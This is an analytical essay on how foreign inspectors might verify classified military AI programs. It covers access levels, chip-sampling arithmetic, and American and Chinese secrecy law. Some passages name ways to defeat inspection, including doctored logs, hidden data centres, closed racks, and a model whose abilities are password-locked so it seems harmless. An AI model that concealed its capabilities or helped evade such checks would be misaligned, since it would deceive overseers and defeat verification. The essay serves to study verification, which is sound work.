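# Whether foreign technical inspectors could be cleared to examine classified AI programs

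## What it means to clear an inspector, and why secret AI work raises the question

An international agreement to limit advanced AI would need some way for each government to check on the others, but some of the most advanced AI work is secret. Suppose two rival states agree to declare every training run above a set size. A training run is the computation that produces an AI model, usually on thousands of specialised chips. One state trains some of its models on a military base. It declares its civilian runs in full but says only that no run on the base is above the set size. The other state can take this on trust or ask to send an inspector.

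An article in War on the Rocks, a website on defence policy, describes nearly this agreement between the United States and China. Each would give notice of any run above a fixed amount of computation. A jointly governed secretariat would compare records of chip use with chip inventories, and would request access to a site when the evidence suggested cheating. The modest aim is to give each country some warning of what the other is doing while both go on building larger models. In such an arrangement, the host state is the one whose facility or program is inspected, and the inspecting state is the one that wants assurance that the host is keeping the agreement. The United States and China would each be both.

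A data centre on a military base is a plausible case. According to the U.S. Army's *Army reaches conditional agreement with private industry for hyperscaled data centers* (2026), two companies won the right to negotiate for very large commercial data centres on Army land, one on about 1,384 acres at Fort Bliss in Texas and the other on about 1,201 acres at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah. The deals were not yet final, but an Army spokesperson quoted in Truthout's *Wall Street Is Pairing Up With the Army to Build Data Centers* said that the Army would take its rent in computing capacity for "our warfighting needs" and the developers could sell spare capacity commercially. Wilkins (2026) reported in *US Army Declares Plan to Build Private AI Data Centers* that by late November 2026 the Army was seeking developers for sites at nine bases.

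### What a classified AI program may contain

The most valuable item is usually the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies them has the model, and the owner cannot take it back.

Weights may also hold other secrets. In March 2026 the Pentagon was planning to let AI companies train models on classified data, according to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, which relayed reporting by MIT Technology Review. Until then, models could read classified documents but did not learn from them. Under the plan, a copy of a commercial model would be trained on classified data in an accredited data centre, which would embed surveillance reports and battlefield assessments in the model itself. Someone who stole those weights might be able to extract some of that intelligence. The training data is a separate secret,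 and losing it would perhaps be worse, since an intelligence report can reveal how an agency got its information.

Secret AI work also includes mission software, the programs that connect a model to military work. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the Pentagon already runs commercial frontier models inside classified systems, including Maven, a military platform from Palantir. The underlying model in such a system may be close to one the public can buy. The military wants to hide what it has built around the model and what it uses the model for.

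*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) names models, data and code as the information that checking must above all protect from theft. A military program also has to protect how many chips it has and where they are. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) points out that armed forces that see chips as a crucial part of their power will not want a rival to know the location of every one. The same information would help someone planning a cyberattack. Nobody can hide a data centre the size of the one planned for Fort Bliss, but it is much easier to keep secret which of its machines serve the Army and on what work.

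### Why an exemption leaves a gap

The obvious way to avoid having to clear inspectors is to leave military and intelligence work out of the agreement. Nuclear testing offers a precedent. In early 1963 the Soviet Union was offering three on-site inspections a year to police a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States was asking for seven. The two governments disagreed about other things too, and they never agreed on a complete ban. The treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, the ones that called for inspectors. An exemption can therefore make a treaty possible, but this one left out the activity that was hardest to check.

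Exempting bases from inspection could seriously weaken the verification of AI rules. Baker and colleagues divide verification into two tasks. The first is to confirm that the declared uses of large-scale computing follow the rules, and the second is to confirm that there are no undeclared uses. The second task requires that the host account for the use of every known AI data centre and that no hidden ones exist. If a known data centre is on an exempt base, nobody outside can account for its use, so the second task fails however thorough the checks on civilian runs are.

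The size of the largest run a state could hide is the number of chips left out of its accounts, times the useful operations each performs per second, times the number of seconds they run. As an illustration, suppose the base has 20,000 chips and each performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. Together they perform 8 × 10¹⁸ a second, or about 7 × 10²³ a day. If the agreement requires a declaration at 10²⁶ operations, the base could reach that threshold in about 145 days without declaring anything.

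Harack and colleagues make the same point, starting from the uses of computing power that the host accounts for. Because a country's computing power is finite and largely known, each of those uses leaves less for a hidden one. They also make the deliberately pessimistic assumption that developers will be able to spread a large run over several distant sites with little loss of efficiency. If that is right, even a small exempt site matters, because it can handle part of a run whose other parts each look harmless.

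Mixed use makes an exemption even harder to define. If the exemption covers places, a commercial laboratory could rent spare capacity on an Army base and the agreement would no longer cover its run. If it covers only runs with a military purpose, someone has to examine a run to confirm that it qualifies. Harack and colleagues list keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites among their best practices for verification, but the Army's leasing program does the opposite.

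An agreement meant to stop commercial models from helping terrorists could probably tolerate such an exemption, at least while the military share of computing stayed small. The Biological Weapons Convention has no verification system, which Harack and colleagues attribute partly to the great powers' belief that secret violations were unlikely to threaten them seriously. It is hard to imagine the United States or China believing the same about the other's military AI.

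### Vetting, clearance, need to know and admission

If an agreement on AI covers secret work, someone or something has to examine that work. People usually say the host country would "clear" the inspectors, but that word can refer to several different acts.

Vetting is the investigation of a person's identity, debts and foreign contacts. A government may then grant a security clearance, which is a formal finding that it can trust the person with classified information up to a stated level. A clearance alone does not entitle anyone to see a particular secret. Officials must also establish that the person needs the information for a specific task, a requirement called need to know. A cleared submarine engineer, for example, is not entitled to see an intelligence agency's training data. A host can also admit someone who has no clearance, provided it arranges the visit so that the visitor sees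 nothing classified, or as little as the two sides have agreed. Staff cover equipment, fix the route and escort the visitor, an arrangement that arms control negotiators call managed access.

These rules are strict even within the United States. Under the Pentagon's training plan, AI company staff would get access to the classified data only in rare cases and with a clearance, even though the model would be their own company's product.

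A government that grants a security clearance expects the holder to keep its secrets from outsiders, especially foreign governments, but a foreign inspector's job is to report to one. Allies can reduce this conflict because they already share secrets and have rules for doing so. Rivals mostly cannot, because the host would have to certify as trustworthy someone who works for the government it is hiding things from. Between rivals, the practical question is therefore usually whether the host could admit an inspector without a clearance and still show enough to settle anything.

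Need to know is the more useful idea here because it depends on what the agreement limits. If it limits the size of training runs, inspectors need to know about chips and running time, and may never need access to the weights. Baker and colleagues give a different example, a rule that developers must test future frontier models for how much they would increase access to weapons of mass destruction. Checking that rule requires running tests on the model itself.

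The two jobs call for different people. An inspector examines buildings and hardware. An assessor judges compliance from code, data or models shown in a controlled place, and may never visit the base. One person could do both jobs, but the risks to the host differ, because an inspector will remember rooms, cables and racks, while an assessor may learn how the model works.

### The conflict between reassurance and exposure

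Evidence that reassures the inspecting state may also give it military intelligence about the host. According to War on the Rocks, a monitor confirming that a run stayed below the limit might ask for chip inventories, the layout of connections between chips, their usage levels, the traffic between them and details of the computation. The same records could show how fast the host can mobilise its computing power, where the bottlenecks are and which facilities support national security work, even if everyone acts in good faith.

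Specialists call this the transparency-security tradeoff, and the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman have built a formal model of it to explain why arms control is rare. Harack and colleagues say its severity depends on how sensitive the information is, how much the check reveals beyond the point at issue, and what the inspecting state can find out on its own. If that state has already learned from satellites and spies everything an inspection would reveal, the inspection does no further harm to the host's security.

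A state may keep inspectors out to protect secrets other than its weapons. According to an account that Harack and colleagues cite, Saddam Hussein obstructed United Nations inspectors in Iraq because he feared that they would expose the security apparatus that protected his rule and that foreign powers would use the knowledge to attack it. A state that has exaggerated its military power may also refuse inspections to hide its weakness, even if it is breaking no rule, and the inspecting state may well misread the refusal as a sign of guilt.

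In principle, a check that revealed only its result would avoid the conflict, though War on the Rocks doubts that it is so simple. A long series of results could still reveal the timing of a laboratory's experiments, especially when combined with satellite images, power consumption and hiring records. The inspecting state can also store what it receives and analyse it again years later with better AI. The host therefore has to guess what its rival will eventually be able to infer, which is hard for any security service, and a cautious one will assume it is a lot. Caroline Zier, a former Pentagon official now at OpenAI, similarly advised negotiators in any US-China talks on AI to watch what they can expect to learn in return for what they share, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

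### Five arrangements and three tests

As of late November 2026, there is no public record of a foreign inspector examining a classified AI program. That month, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how this would work in practice. Their other AI talks concern incident warnings and testing methods, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). The two countries are also discussing reciprocal visits, but these are to nuclear sites, according to Scripps News' *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits*.

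Governments that wanted such an inspection would have five broad arrangements to choose from:

1. Inspectors from an allied country, whose clearances the host recognises under a security agreement, meaning a treaty or arrangement by which governments protect each other's classified information.
2. Nationals of the rival state, whom the host admits without clearance.
3. Staff from neutral countries or from an international organisation.
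4. The host's own cleared staff, working under outside supervision.
5. Automated systems that examine the secret material and report only a verdict.

Each has to pass three tests. The first is whether the host state could tolerate a leak. A prudent host will assume that whatever a foreign inspector sees will reach a foreign intelligence service, and will ask how much harm that would do. Leaked model weights would do more harm than a leaked chip count, because they give a rival the whole model at once, while the count goes out of date as the host buys more chips.

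The inspecting state must be able to believe the result. This is difficult because the claim is usually a negative one, that no oversized run took place. Harack and colleagues observe that a state can prove it has a capability by demonstrating it once, but may need a great deal of evidence of several kinds to prove it lacks one. Belief also comes in degrees. The 1963 figures of three and seven inspections were political judgements about how much doubt each government could tolerate, rather than numbers derived by seismologists.

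National secrecy laws also restrict what officials may show to foreigners, so someone in the host government needs the legal power to authorise the visit and everything the inspector will see.

An arrangement that does well on one test tends to do badly on another. The host's own staff would leak little and raise few legal difficulties, but a rival has no obvious reason to believe them. The rival would believe its own engineers, but the host wants them on the base least of all. Automated checking might avoid this problem if both governments trusted the equipment, but that equipment is mostly unbuilt. Harack and colleagues judge that rules on data-centre computing cannot be verified today but could be after about five years of serious effort.

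## What an inspector would have to see, and what each level of access gives away

What an inspector needs to know depends on the rule the host state has accepted, so a sensible negotiator would settle on the lowest level of access that lets the inspector check compliance with that rule. The last column of this table assumes that the host has covered screens and labels and has agreed to release the figures the inspector came to collect.

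| Level of access | Question it can answer | What the host gives away | Does the visitor need a clearance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside of the building and power supply | Is there a large data centre here, and is it running? | Location, rough size, place in the power grid | No |
| Walk through the halls | Is the building what the host declared? | Layout, security arrangements, whatever else is on the site | Usually not, with an escort |
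| Counting and identifying chips | How much computing power is here, and have any chips left? | Military computing capacity | Usually not |
| Cabling and network equipment | Could these chips work together on one large training run? | How the system is built and where it is weak | Perhaps, near secure network equipment |
| Usage logs | What does the host say the chips did? | Pace and priorities of the work | Yes, unless the host cuts the logs down to chips and hours |
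| Re-running a sample of the work | Are the logs true? | Weights, code and data, to whoever controls the computer | Yes, for anyone who can see the material |
| Testing the model | What can the model do? | Its abilities, and perhaps secrets from its training data | Yes, if it learned from classified data |
| Reading weights, code or training data | How did the host make the model, and does it hide anything? | Nearly everything | Yes |

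### The outside of the building and its power supply

The lowest level of access may not require a visit. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) notes that commercial satellites can show details less than a metre across, such as specialised cooling units, and that infrared cameras can detect the heat from the chips. Electricity use gives a better idea of size. If each of the 20,000 chips at the imaginary base draws 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, together they draw 30 megawatts. A steady draw of 60 megawatts would suggest that the host has declared about half of its chips.

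Wasil and colleagues point out that a cheating state could hide a data centre by building it underground, pumping its heat into a large body of water or putting it inside a power plant. A host with a declared data centre on a known base only has to hide what the machines are doing. According to Harack and colleagues, nobody can yet reliably tell from power data what kind of work chips are doing, even when the operator is not trying to disguise it.

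Finer measurements might help, but they are riskier for the host. Harack and colleagues cite a finding that someone who samples a chip's power use 1,000 times a second can extract data from it, even when protective hardware hides the computation. A monthly meter reading carries no such risk. The host may still object if the inspecting state wants figures for the whole grid, because they would show where all the major loads are.

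### Halls, chips and cables

Once inside, an inspector can compare the building with the plans the host submitted and then examine the chips. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes how to check a chip. The inspector first matches its serial number, which the manufacturer has often burned into it, with the number on the host's list to confirm that the host has not secretly sold the chip. The inspector then reads the chip's activity log and looks for physical signs of tampering. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that inspectors also install security cameras after the first count to ensure that no chips leave the building.

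Counting chips requires no new technology. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection "currently deployable" and lists its main limits as labour and the gaps between visits. This rating concerns engineering, and a host may still refuse inspection. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, likewise covers technical feasibility and sets aside legal and sovereignty problems.

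A chip count shows the most computing a site could do. That may be all the inspecting state needs if a treaty caps computing power at each site. It is not enough if the treaty limits the size of training runs and the host has enough chips to exceed the limit, as the imaginary base does.

Inspectors can sometimes tell from the cabling whether chips could be used for a large training run. During training, chips constantly exchange large updates to the model, whereas a model answering questions mostly sends and receives text. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest dividing the chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. Such a group could run a model for users but could not efficiently join a large training run. Inspectors would have to examine the network equipment and make sure nobody changed it later, but they would not need to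 see code. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, also provides for limits on connections and continuous on-site verification. Its precedent for the constant presence of inspectors is the American meat industry, where plants may not slaughter animals unless government inspectors are there.

Inspecting the cables is probably the best arrangement available to a secret program, because inspectors can answer a question about training from the hardware alone. But the host has to give up large-scale training on those chips. If a military wants to train its own models right up to the permitted size, it needs the fast connections, and then inspecting the cables would prove very little.

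### How much a visitor can learn by looking

Harack and colleagues argue that a host should find this kind of inspection fairly easy to tolerate. They think it "exceedingly unlikely" that someone using only human senses would learn anything highly sensitive inside a data centre. Such a visitor could see the building layout, the hardware inventory and the connections, which are what an inspector would be there to examine. They also point out that inspectors worked successfully in much more sensitive places under the INF Treaty, the 1987 agreement that eliminated American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles.

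Inspectors surely could not learn a model's weights or training data by looking at the hardware. The weights are numbers in a chip's memory, and a rack analysing intercepted phone calls looks the same as one drafting press releases.

The argument is weaker for hardware. An inventory can still be sensitive even if the inspector came to check it, and Harack and colleagues themselves accept that armed forces may want to hide where their chips are. A visit to a huge commercial data centre on Army land may add little to satellite images and company announcements, but an intelligence agency might consider its chip count one of its more important secrets. A visitor may also notice faces, name badges and unit names on doors, though an escort can keep most of these out of sight.

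The restriction to "only human senses" also matters, because a visitor with a concealed sensor could record electrical signals, and one left alone for a minute could plant a device. The host would presumably search visitors and supply their tools, but then the inspecting state would have to trust those tools.

Harack and colleagues make an exception for AI hardware that shares a site with military assets. Even a glance at advanced weaponry or industrial equipment can reveal something important, so the walk from the gate to the data hall may be riskier than anything inside the hall. They advise states to start keeping AI data centres away from such assets before there is any treaty. Otherwise, a government that later wants an agreement may find inspection impossible or have to move many machines quickly. This is good advice for new commercial data centres, which can usually be built elsewhere.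 The computers a rival would most want to check are much harder to separate, because they serve a weapons laboratory or have to stay inside a secure compound.

If the chips are already housed with classified work on a military base, the host could bring them to the inspector. Shavit notes that AI chips generally sit in servers that are easy to remove, so the host could take out the storage and send selected servers to a neutral site. The inspector would not enter the base, but would not see how the chips had been connected or what was next to them either. The military would have to be sure that no classified data remained in the servers, and some security officers would probably refuse to let the servers leave.

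### Usage logs

A usage log records which jobs ran on which chips and for how long. Inspectors can use it for compute accounting, in which they subtract the chip time used by declared jobs from the chip time available and check whether enough is left for a forbidden run.

A run of 10²⁶ operations, the size the host would have to declare, takes about 69 million of the roughly 175 million chip-hours the imaginary base has each year. Once inspectors have confirmed what the chips were doing for 106 million of those chip-hours, or about 60%, too few remain for an undeclared run of that size. In principle, the host could keep its most secret jobs entirely private if they fit in the other 40%. However, the allowance would have to cover the whole country, because ten bases with 40% each could together carry out several forbidden runs.

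Even a bare list of jobs shows which projects have priority and when an agency is rushing. If the host removes everything except chip numbers and hours, it could perhaps show the list to someone without a clearance. But logs are easy to falsify, and Wasil and colleagues list "doctoring logs" among the ways to defeat an inspection.

Shavit's remedy is to have the chip record its own work. At random moments, firmware (the basic software that controls the chip) would pause the computation and store a short digital fingerprint of whatever part of the model was in memory. Nobody could read the weights from the fingerprint, but the host would later have to produce records of a training run that matched it. The same chips also run other heavy calculations, such as climate modelling, and Shavit found no straightforward way for the chip to distinguish them from AI training. He concluded that some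 chips would have to be exempt until someone solved this problem. A military that runs weapons simulations could cite them to claim the exemption.

### How many chips or jobs to check

Inspectors do not have to examine every chip. Suppose that a share p of the chips took part in a violation and that an inspector picks n of them at random. Each pick misses the violation with probability 1 − p, so all n picks miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of catching at least one is therefore

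1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 1% of the chips are bad and the inspector checks 300 at random, the chance of finding at least one bad chip is about 95%. This chance depends on the share of bad chips and hardly at all on the total number, so 300 checks work about as well on a million chips as on 20,000. If the share falls to 0.1%, the inspector needs about 3,000 checks for the same result. The same formula works for logged jobs.

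Shavit based his inspection plan on this kind of calculation and derived the share, p, from the run itself. A run that requires H operations over T days needs H/(aT) chips, where a is the number of operations each chip performs a day. If the host has C chips in all, p = H/(aTC). A year-long run of 10²⁶ operations would occupy about 40% of the imaginary base, and six random checks would give a 95% chance of catching it. If the host spread the run across a national stock of one million similar chips, the share would fall to about 0.8% and the inspectors would need about 380 checks for the same chance.

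For a worldwide system, Shavit assumed ten million chips, each several times as fast as those on the imaginary base. He wanted a 90% chance of catching any run of 10²⁵ operations within 30 days of its end. That would take about 232,000 checks a year, or 232 inspectors if each can check 1,000 chips a year. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, had 280 inspectors in 2021. By the same arithmetic, a limit of 10²⁶ operations would need about a tenth as many inspectors as a limit of 10²⁵. A fingerprint from early in a run shows only a model that is still below the limit, so Shavit's guarantee covers only runs of at least twice the permitted size.

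At that rate, the 300 checks in the first example would take five inspectors about three weeks, while examining all 20,000 chips on the base would take one inspector 20 years. Harack and colleagues therefore want a full inspection only at the start, followed by random checks and by return visits when the host replaces equipment or the inspecting state raises a suspicion. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests limiting inspectors to randomly chosen chips or racks, where they would look for tampering with remote monitoring equipment. A small team also gives the host fewer foreigners to watch.

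All of this depends on assumptions that a determined state would try to break. If the host can alter the logs undetected, an inspector can check 300 chips and will find nothing wrong. The list of chips must also be complete, because the inspector cannot pick a chip that is not on it. This is a serious problem for managed access on a military base. If the host closes 5% of the racks to inspectors, it can put the forbidden run there, and they will have no chance of catching it however many other racks they examine.

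The check must also be reliable. If it detects only half the violations it is used on, 300 checks give a 78% chance of finding one instead of 95%, and if it detects one in ten, the chance falls to 26%. A check that wrongly flags 1% of innocent chips will also produce about three false accusations in every 300 checks, and each could lead to a demand for deeper access.

Sampling jobs is also difficult because they vary enormously in size. If a forbidden run is one entry in a log of 10,000, 300 random checks have only a 3% chance of including it. Inspectors can fix this by making a job's chance of selection proportional to the chip time it used.

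Shavit's arithmetic still holds, but some of his inputs have changed. Ten million chips was more than five times the world's stock in 2022. By 2025, Harack and colleagues were describing a stock of millions of AI chips, growing towards tens of millions. With a larger stock, inspectors need to make more checks to catch a run of the same size. The fingerprinting firmware was still not available when Harack and colleagues wrote, so they mostly built their own proposals without it.

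Recent work uses evidence from outside the chip instead. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) is about checking declared work by measuring the electric current flowing into a chip. The measurements come from a single Nvidia H200, so they don't show whether the method would work in a hall with 20,000 chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the traffic between a data centre and the outside world, which would give inspectors raw evidence to compare with the logs. This method isn't meant to find undeclared chips, so someone would still have to count the chips on site.

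### Re-running the work and testing the model

A log can also be false from the start. One way to check is to repeat a short stretch of the training from a saved copy of the model and see whether the result roughly matches the host's records. This requires the weights, code and data, so a host would probably agree only if the check ran on a computer that both sides trusted and that revealed only whether the records matched. On any other computer, everyone with access to the material would need a clearance.

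Some rules concern what a model can do, such as whether it would help someone build a biological weapon. A tester can check this by asking the model questions, without seeing its weights. If the military is using a more or less ordinary commercial model, the answers will reveal little that the public version would not.

A model that has learned from classified data is much harder to inspect safely, because its answers might contain some of that data. The host could insist on a cleared tester. It could also filter the answers, but the inspecting state would then wonder what the filter was removing. A copy from before the classified training would be safer to show, but it would not be the model the military was using.

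According to Scher and Thiergart, it is hard to ensure that the right model is being tested, even when no classified data is involved, and the science of testing is still at an early stage. The inspecting state also has secrets to protect, because a host that knew the test questions could train the model to pass. Harack and colleagues therefore advise governments to keep some of their tests private. They also warn that a developer could lock an ability behind a password, so that the model would seem harmless to anyone without the password. To rule that out, someone may have to examine the code used to make the model.

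### Reading weights, code and training data

At this level the main problem is the assessor's memory. Harack and colleagues observe that a person's memory, unlike a computer's, cannot be provably erased. They think the code may be the most sensitive thing a host would have to declare, because it can contain the developer's own discoveries. An expert might understand an important new method in an afternoon and remember it for life.

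The danger with weights is that someone will copy them, which guards and searches can help prevent. The largest models and training sets run from gigabytes to petabytes, and Harack and colleagues doubt that a person looking through them would learn much that software could not find. Training data can also be stolen, but even reading it is a risk, because a reader might identify an informant from a single intelligence report.

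Letting outsiders read code has some precedent. Microsoft and Huawei have both given governments access to their source code in tightly controlled rooms. But both companies had a commercial reason to reassure their customers, and a military has no such reason to show its code to a rival.

Harack and colleagues write that a host might afterwards bar assessors from working for any government or major AI company for some years. At the extreme, it might require them to live and work for years in a place with no outside connections, which Harack and colleagues consider unworkable in most cases. A clearance would be a poor substitute, because it relies partly on the threat of punishment, and the host usually cannot punish a foreign official who has gone home.

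*The Closing Window* (2026) describes a crude last resort for cases where the host will not open its code and the inspecting state does not trust the monitoring equipment. States would switch off or disconnect their AI chips and let inspectors from rival states confirm that the chips have no power. The inspectors would learn how many chips there were and almost nothing about what the host had done with them. But the military would have to stop using the systems it was trying to keep secret.

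## What national secrecy law lets a foreign inspector see

Even if the United States agreed to let foreign inspectors into a classified data centre, and both sides settled what the inspectors needed to see, officials there would still need legal authority to show it to them. American law is a useful guide because inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) have long visited some American nuclear sites. A federal regulation lets companies show these inspectors certain classified information. A 2006 act of Congress is much more restrictive, and an AI agreement could borrow from either.

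### Classified information at civil nuclear sites

The regulation, section 95.36 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR 95.36), applies to companies licensed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the civil nuclear regulator. These companies must normally keep classified information away from all foreign visitors, but there is an exception for international inspectors. The full text is in eCFR's *Facility Security Clearance and Safeguarding of National Security Information and Restricted Data* (1980).

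The NRC confirms in writing that an inspector represents the IAEA, or another international organisation, and may make visits under an established agreement with the United States. Once the inspector presents credentials at the site, the company must show them any National Security Information relevant to the inspection. This is the ordinary kind of classified information, which officials have classified under a presidential order. The company may also hand over copies marked for release to the IAEA if the NRC's authorisation covers it. It must keep a record for five years of each document it released and of the kinds of document the inspector saw.

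The inspector does not need an American clearance for any of this because the NRC's letter takes its place. Relevance to the inspection replaces the need-to-know requirement.

The exception does not extend to Top Secret information, which the NRC's licensees may not receive anyway. It also excludes Restricted Data, a separate legal category that covers the design, manufacture and use of nuclear weapons, the production of special nuclear material such as enriched uranium, and the use of that material to produce energy. At an enrichment plant, for example, an inspector might see a classified record relevant to the inspection, but not secret details of how the machines enrich uranium.

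Companies must also keep classified material from people visiting under any other international agreement, unless that agreement specifically provides for access. An AI treaty would therefore need an explicit clause allowing access to classified information, and it would need its own regulation because the NRC does not regulate data centres. The nuclear model may also change, since the NRC (2026) has proposed a broad rewrite of its security rules, including those for companies that handle classified information.

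### What Congress kept out of inspection

The Additional Protocol is an agreement that gives the IAEA wider access to a country so that it can look for undeclared nuclear activity. When Congress passed the act that put the American version into effect, it added a set of protections. They are now sections 8161 and 8162 of Title 22 of the US Code, in GovInfo's *Foreign Relations and Intercourse*:

- The government may not declare any current or former Defense Department or Energy Department site "of direct national security significance", or open it to inspection under the Protocol.
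- It may not use the Protocol to give out information of that significance about sites associated with the two departments' activities.
- Nothing in the act permits officials to disclose Restricted Data or other classified information to the IAEA.
- Nationals of countries that the State Department has designated as state sponsors of terrorism may not enter the United States to inspect.
- US government personnel must accompany the inspectors at all times.

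The President must also have officials assess, at least every five years, whether secrets are still protected at the sites open to inspection. Before sending the IAEA the first list of sites, the President had to give Congress 60 days' notice and certify that every agency with a security interest in a site had examined it.

Congress was particularly wary of environmental sampling, in which inspectors collect dust, soil or water and test it for traces of nuclear work. A sample can reveal activity that the host country did not mean to show. The President must therefore determine that each proposed use of sampling will not expose anything of direct national security significance, and report this to Congress. A similar rule would make sense for the power and network measurements proposed for AI data centres.

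### How the regulation and the act fit together

The regulation allows companies to show classified information to the IAEA, while the act says that nothing in it permits such disclosure. The wording of the act resolves most of this apparent conflict. Its clause on classified information is a rule about how to read the act, so officials cannot cite the act as their authority to disclose secrets, but they keep any authority they have from elsewhere. A company that follows the regulation relies on the NRC's written authorisation, and it can do so for inspections under the safeguards agreement between the United States and the IAEA, which predates the Protocol.

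The clause on sites prohibits access only for inspections under the Protocol. An IAEA inspector may therefore see a relevant classified document at a licensed civil plant, but cannot use the Protocol to enter a weapons laboratory. This is the natural reading of the two texts, though a cautious government lawyer would probably want Congress to confirm it before applying the same reasoning to classified AI programs.

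For AI, the regulation is the encouraging precedent. Under it, an American official can lawfully let a foreign inspector without a clearance see classified information, and the procedure can be fairly routine. But the regulation covers secrets at civil sites, and in a classified AI program the inspector would often need to examine the secret itself.

The 2006 act is probably a better guide to what Congress would do. Congress excluded military sites when wider inspection might have reached them. This did little to weaken the inspections, because the IAEA was not trying to find out whether the United States had nuclear weapons. The sampling rules show this, since the President may approve sampling only if it is needed to help the IAEA detect undeclared activity in countries *without* nuclear weapons, and setting a good example does not count as a need.

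An AI agreement between the United States and China would exist partly to check American military computing. If Congress copied the 2006 clause, the government could withhold the data centre planned for Fort Bliss from inspectors by finding that it had "direct national security significance". Sections 8161 and 8162 do not define that phrase. China could do the same with its own bases, and the agreement would then have the same gap as one that exempted military sites.

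The other protections would be easier to reuse. China is not on the list of state sponsors of terrorism, so the nationality rule would not exclude Chinese inspectors. Escorts are a sensible precaution in any data centre. But a security assessment every five years would be much too infrequent for AI, because the host might have replaced most of its chips in the meantime.

### Why a foreign inspector cannot get a clearance

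Outside the nuclear exception, a foreign government's inspector by definition cannot qualify for a clearance under the general rules. Executive Order 12968, *Access to Classified Information* (Federal Register, 1995), limits clearances to American citizens who have passed a background investigation. The investigation must show loyalty to the United States and "freedom from conflicting allegiances", and officials must resolve any doubt in favour of national security.

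Foreign citizens can sometimes get a lesser permission called a Limited Access Authorization. The executive order allows it for foreign employees with special expertise, if there are compelling reasons and investigators can check the previous ten years of the person's life. It covers a specific project, and the person may see only what the government could release to their home country. The authorization is not a clearance, goes no higher than Secret and ends with the project, according to *Security Assurances for Personnel & Facilities*, guidance from DCSA, the Defense Department agency that handles these applications. If the person sees anything classified outside that project, the agency treats it as a compromise of classified information.

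The detailed rules for contractors, in the eCFR, also bar the holder from seeing a long list of material, including Top Secret information, Restricted Data, intelligence, communications security information and anything another government supplied in confidence. This would rule out much of a secret AI program. A model trained on surveillance reports probably contains intelligence, and the encryption equipment on a classified network falls under communications security.

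An inspector could not get even this permission. It is reserved for people whose rare skills are urgently needed on an American government contract when no suitable American citizen is readily available. STIG Viewer's *Traditional Security Checklist* (2025), a republished Defense Department checklist, restricts it to non-citizens who do not represent "a foreign government or other entity". A French engineer working for an American defence contractor might qualify, but a treaty inspector from France or China would not. STIG Viewer (2026) adds that a cleared American citizen must keep continuous control of the classified material, so even the engineer could not be left alone with it.

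This matters less than it may seem because the executive order governs employees and others who act for an American agency, and an inspector acts for someone else. The statute behind the order, in GovInfo's *Access to Classified Information*, requires a background investigation for executive-branch employees "except as may be permitted by the President". A government that wanted to show secrets to an inspector would do better to use the rules on disclosure to foreign governments than the clearance system.

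### Disclosing military secrets to another government

The United States shares military secrets with other governments under the National Disclosure Policy, which rests on a 1971 presidential decision. Officials may release classified military information only if doing so fits American foreign policy and does not harm military security. The recipient must be able to protect the information about as well as the United States does. The benefit to the United States must at least equal the value of the information, and officials must release no more than the purpose requires. If a proposed release does not meet the policy, a committee of the main security departments can grant an exception.

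A treaty with a rival would meet some of these conditions surprisingly well. Each side would see the other's program, and what the United States learned might be worth more to its intelligence agencies than the information it gave up. Giving inspectors only the lowest level of access that answers their question would also limit disclosure to what the purpose required.

The condition on protection is much harder to meet. China could promise not to share an inspector's findings with third countries, but it could not credibly promise to keep them from its own armed forces, which the Pentagon most wants to exclude. The committee would have to grant an exception, or the President would have to write a separate rule for treaty inspections.

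A contractor may not disclose classified information abroad until the governments involved have signed an agreement and set out disclosure guidance and security arrangements, according to contractor rules reproduced on CustomsMobile, a trade regulation website. An AI company with a classified Pentagon contract therefore could not decide on its own to let a foreign inspector examine that work, even to show good faith.

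### China, Britain and Russia

China revised its Law on Guarding State Secrets in February 2024, and the revision took effect that May. The law sets three levels of secrecy and covers national defence, foreign affairs, the economy, and science and technology. There is no published limit on what a foreigner may see. The 2010 version required approval from a central or provincial department and a confidentiality agreement with the recipient. The 2024 version requires only that officials follow the relevant state regulations when they give state secrets to foreign recipients, or to foreign staff who need them for their work.

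As the law is written, China's leaders could admit an inspector without amending it. The Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, writes the detailed secrecy rules for military units and could presumably write an exception. But an American negotiator cannot tell from the public text who would have to sign, or what might change their minds. A treaty could address this by naming the Chinese authority that approves access and requiring its written approval before each visit.

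Chinese law would complicate even a simple chip count. Under the 2024 revision of the State Secrets Law, pieces of data may become a state secret when combined, so the total number of chips at all bases could be secret even if the count from one base might be harmless. The revised law also requires officials to protect "work secrets", which are not state secrets but could still do some harm if leaked. An inspector would also need protection from the Counter-Espionage Law, which since 2023 has covered documents and data that bear on national security even if they are not formally secret.

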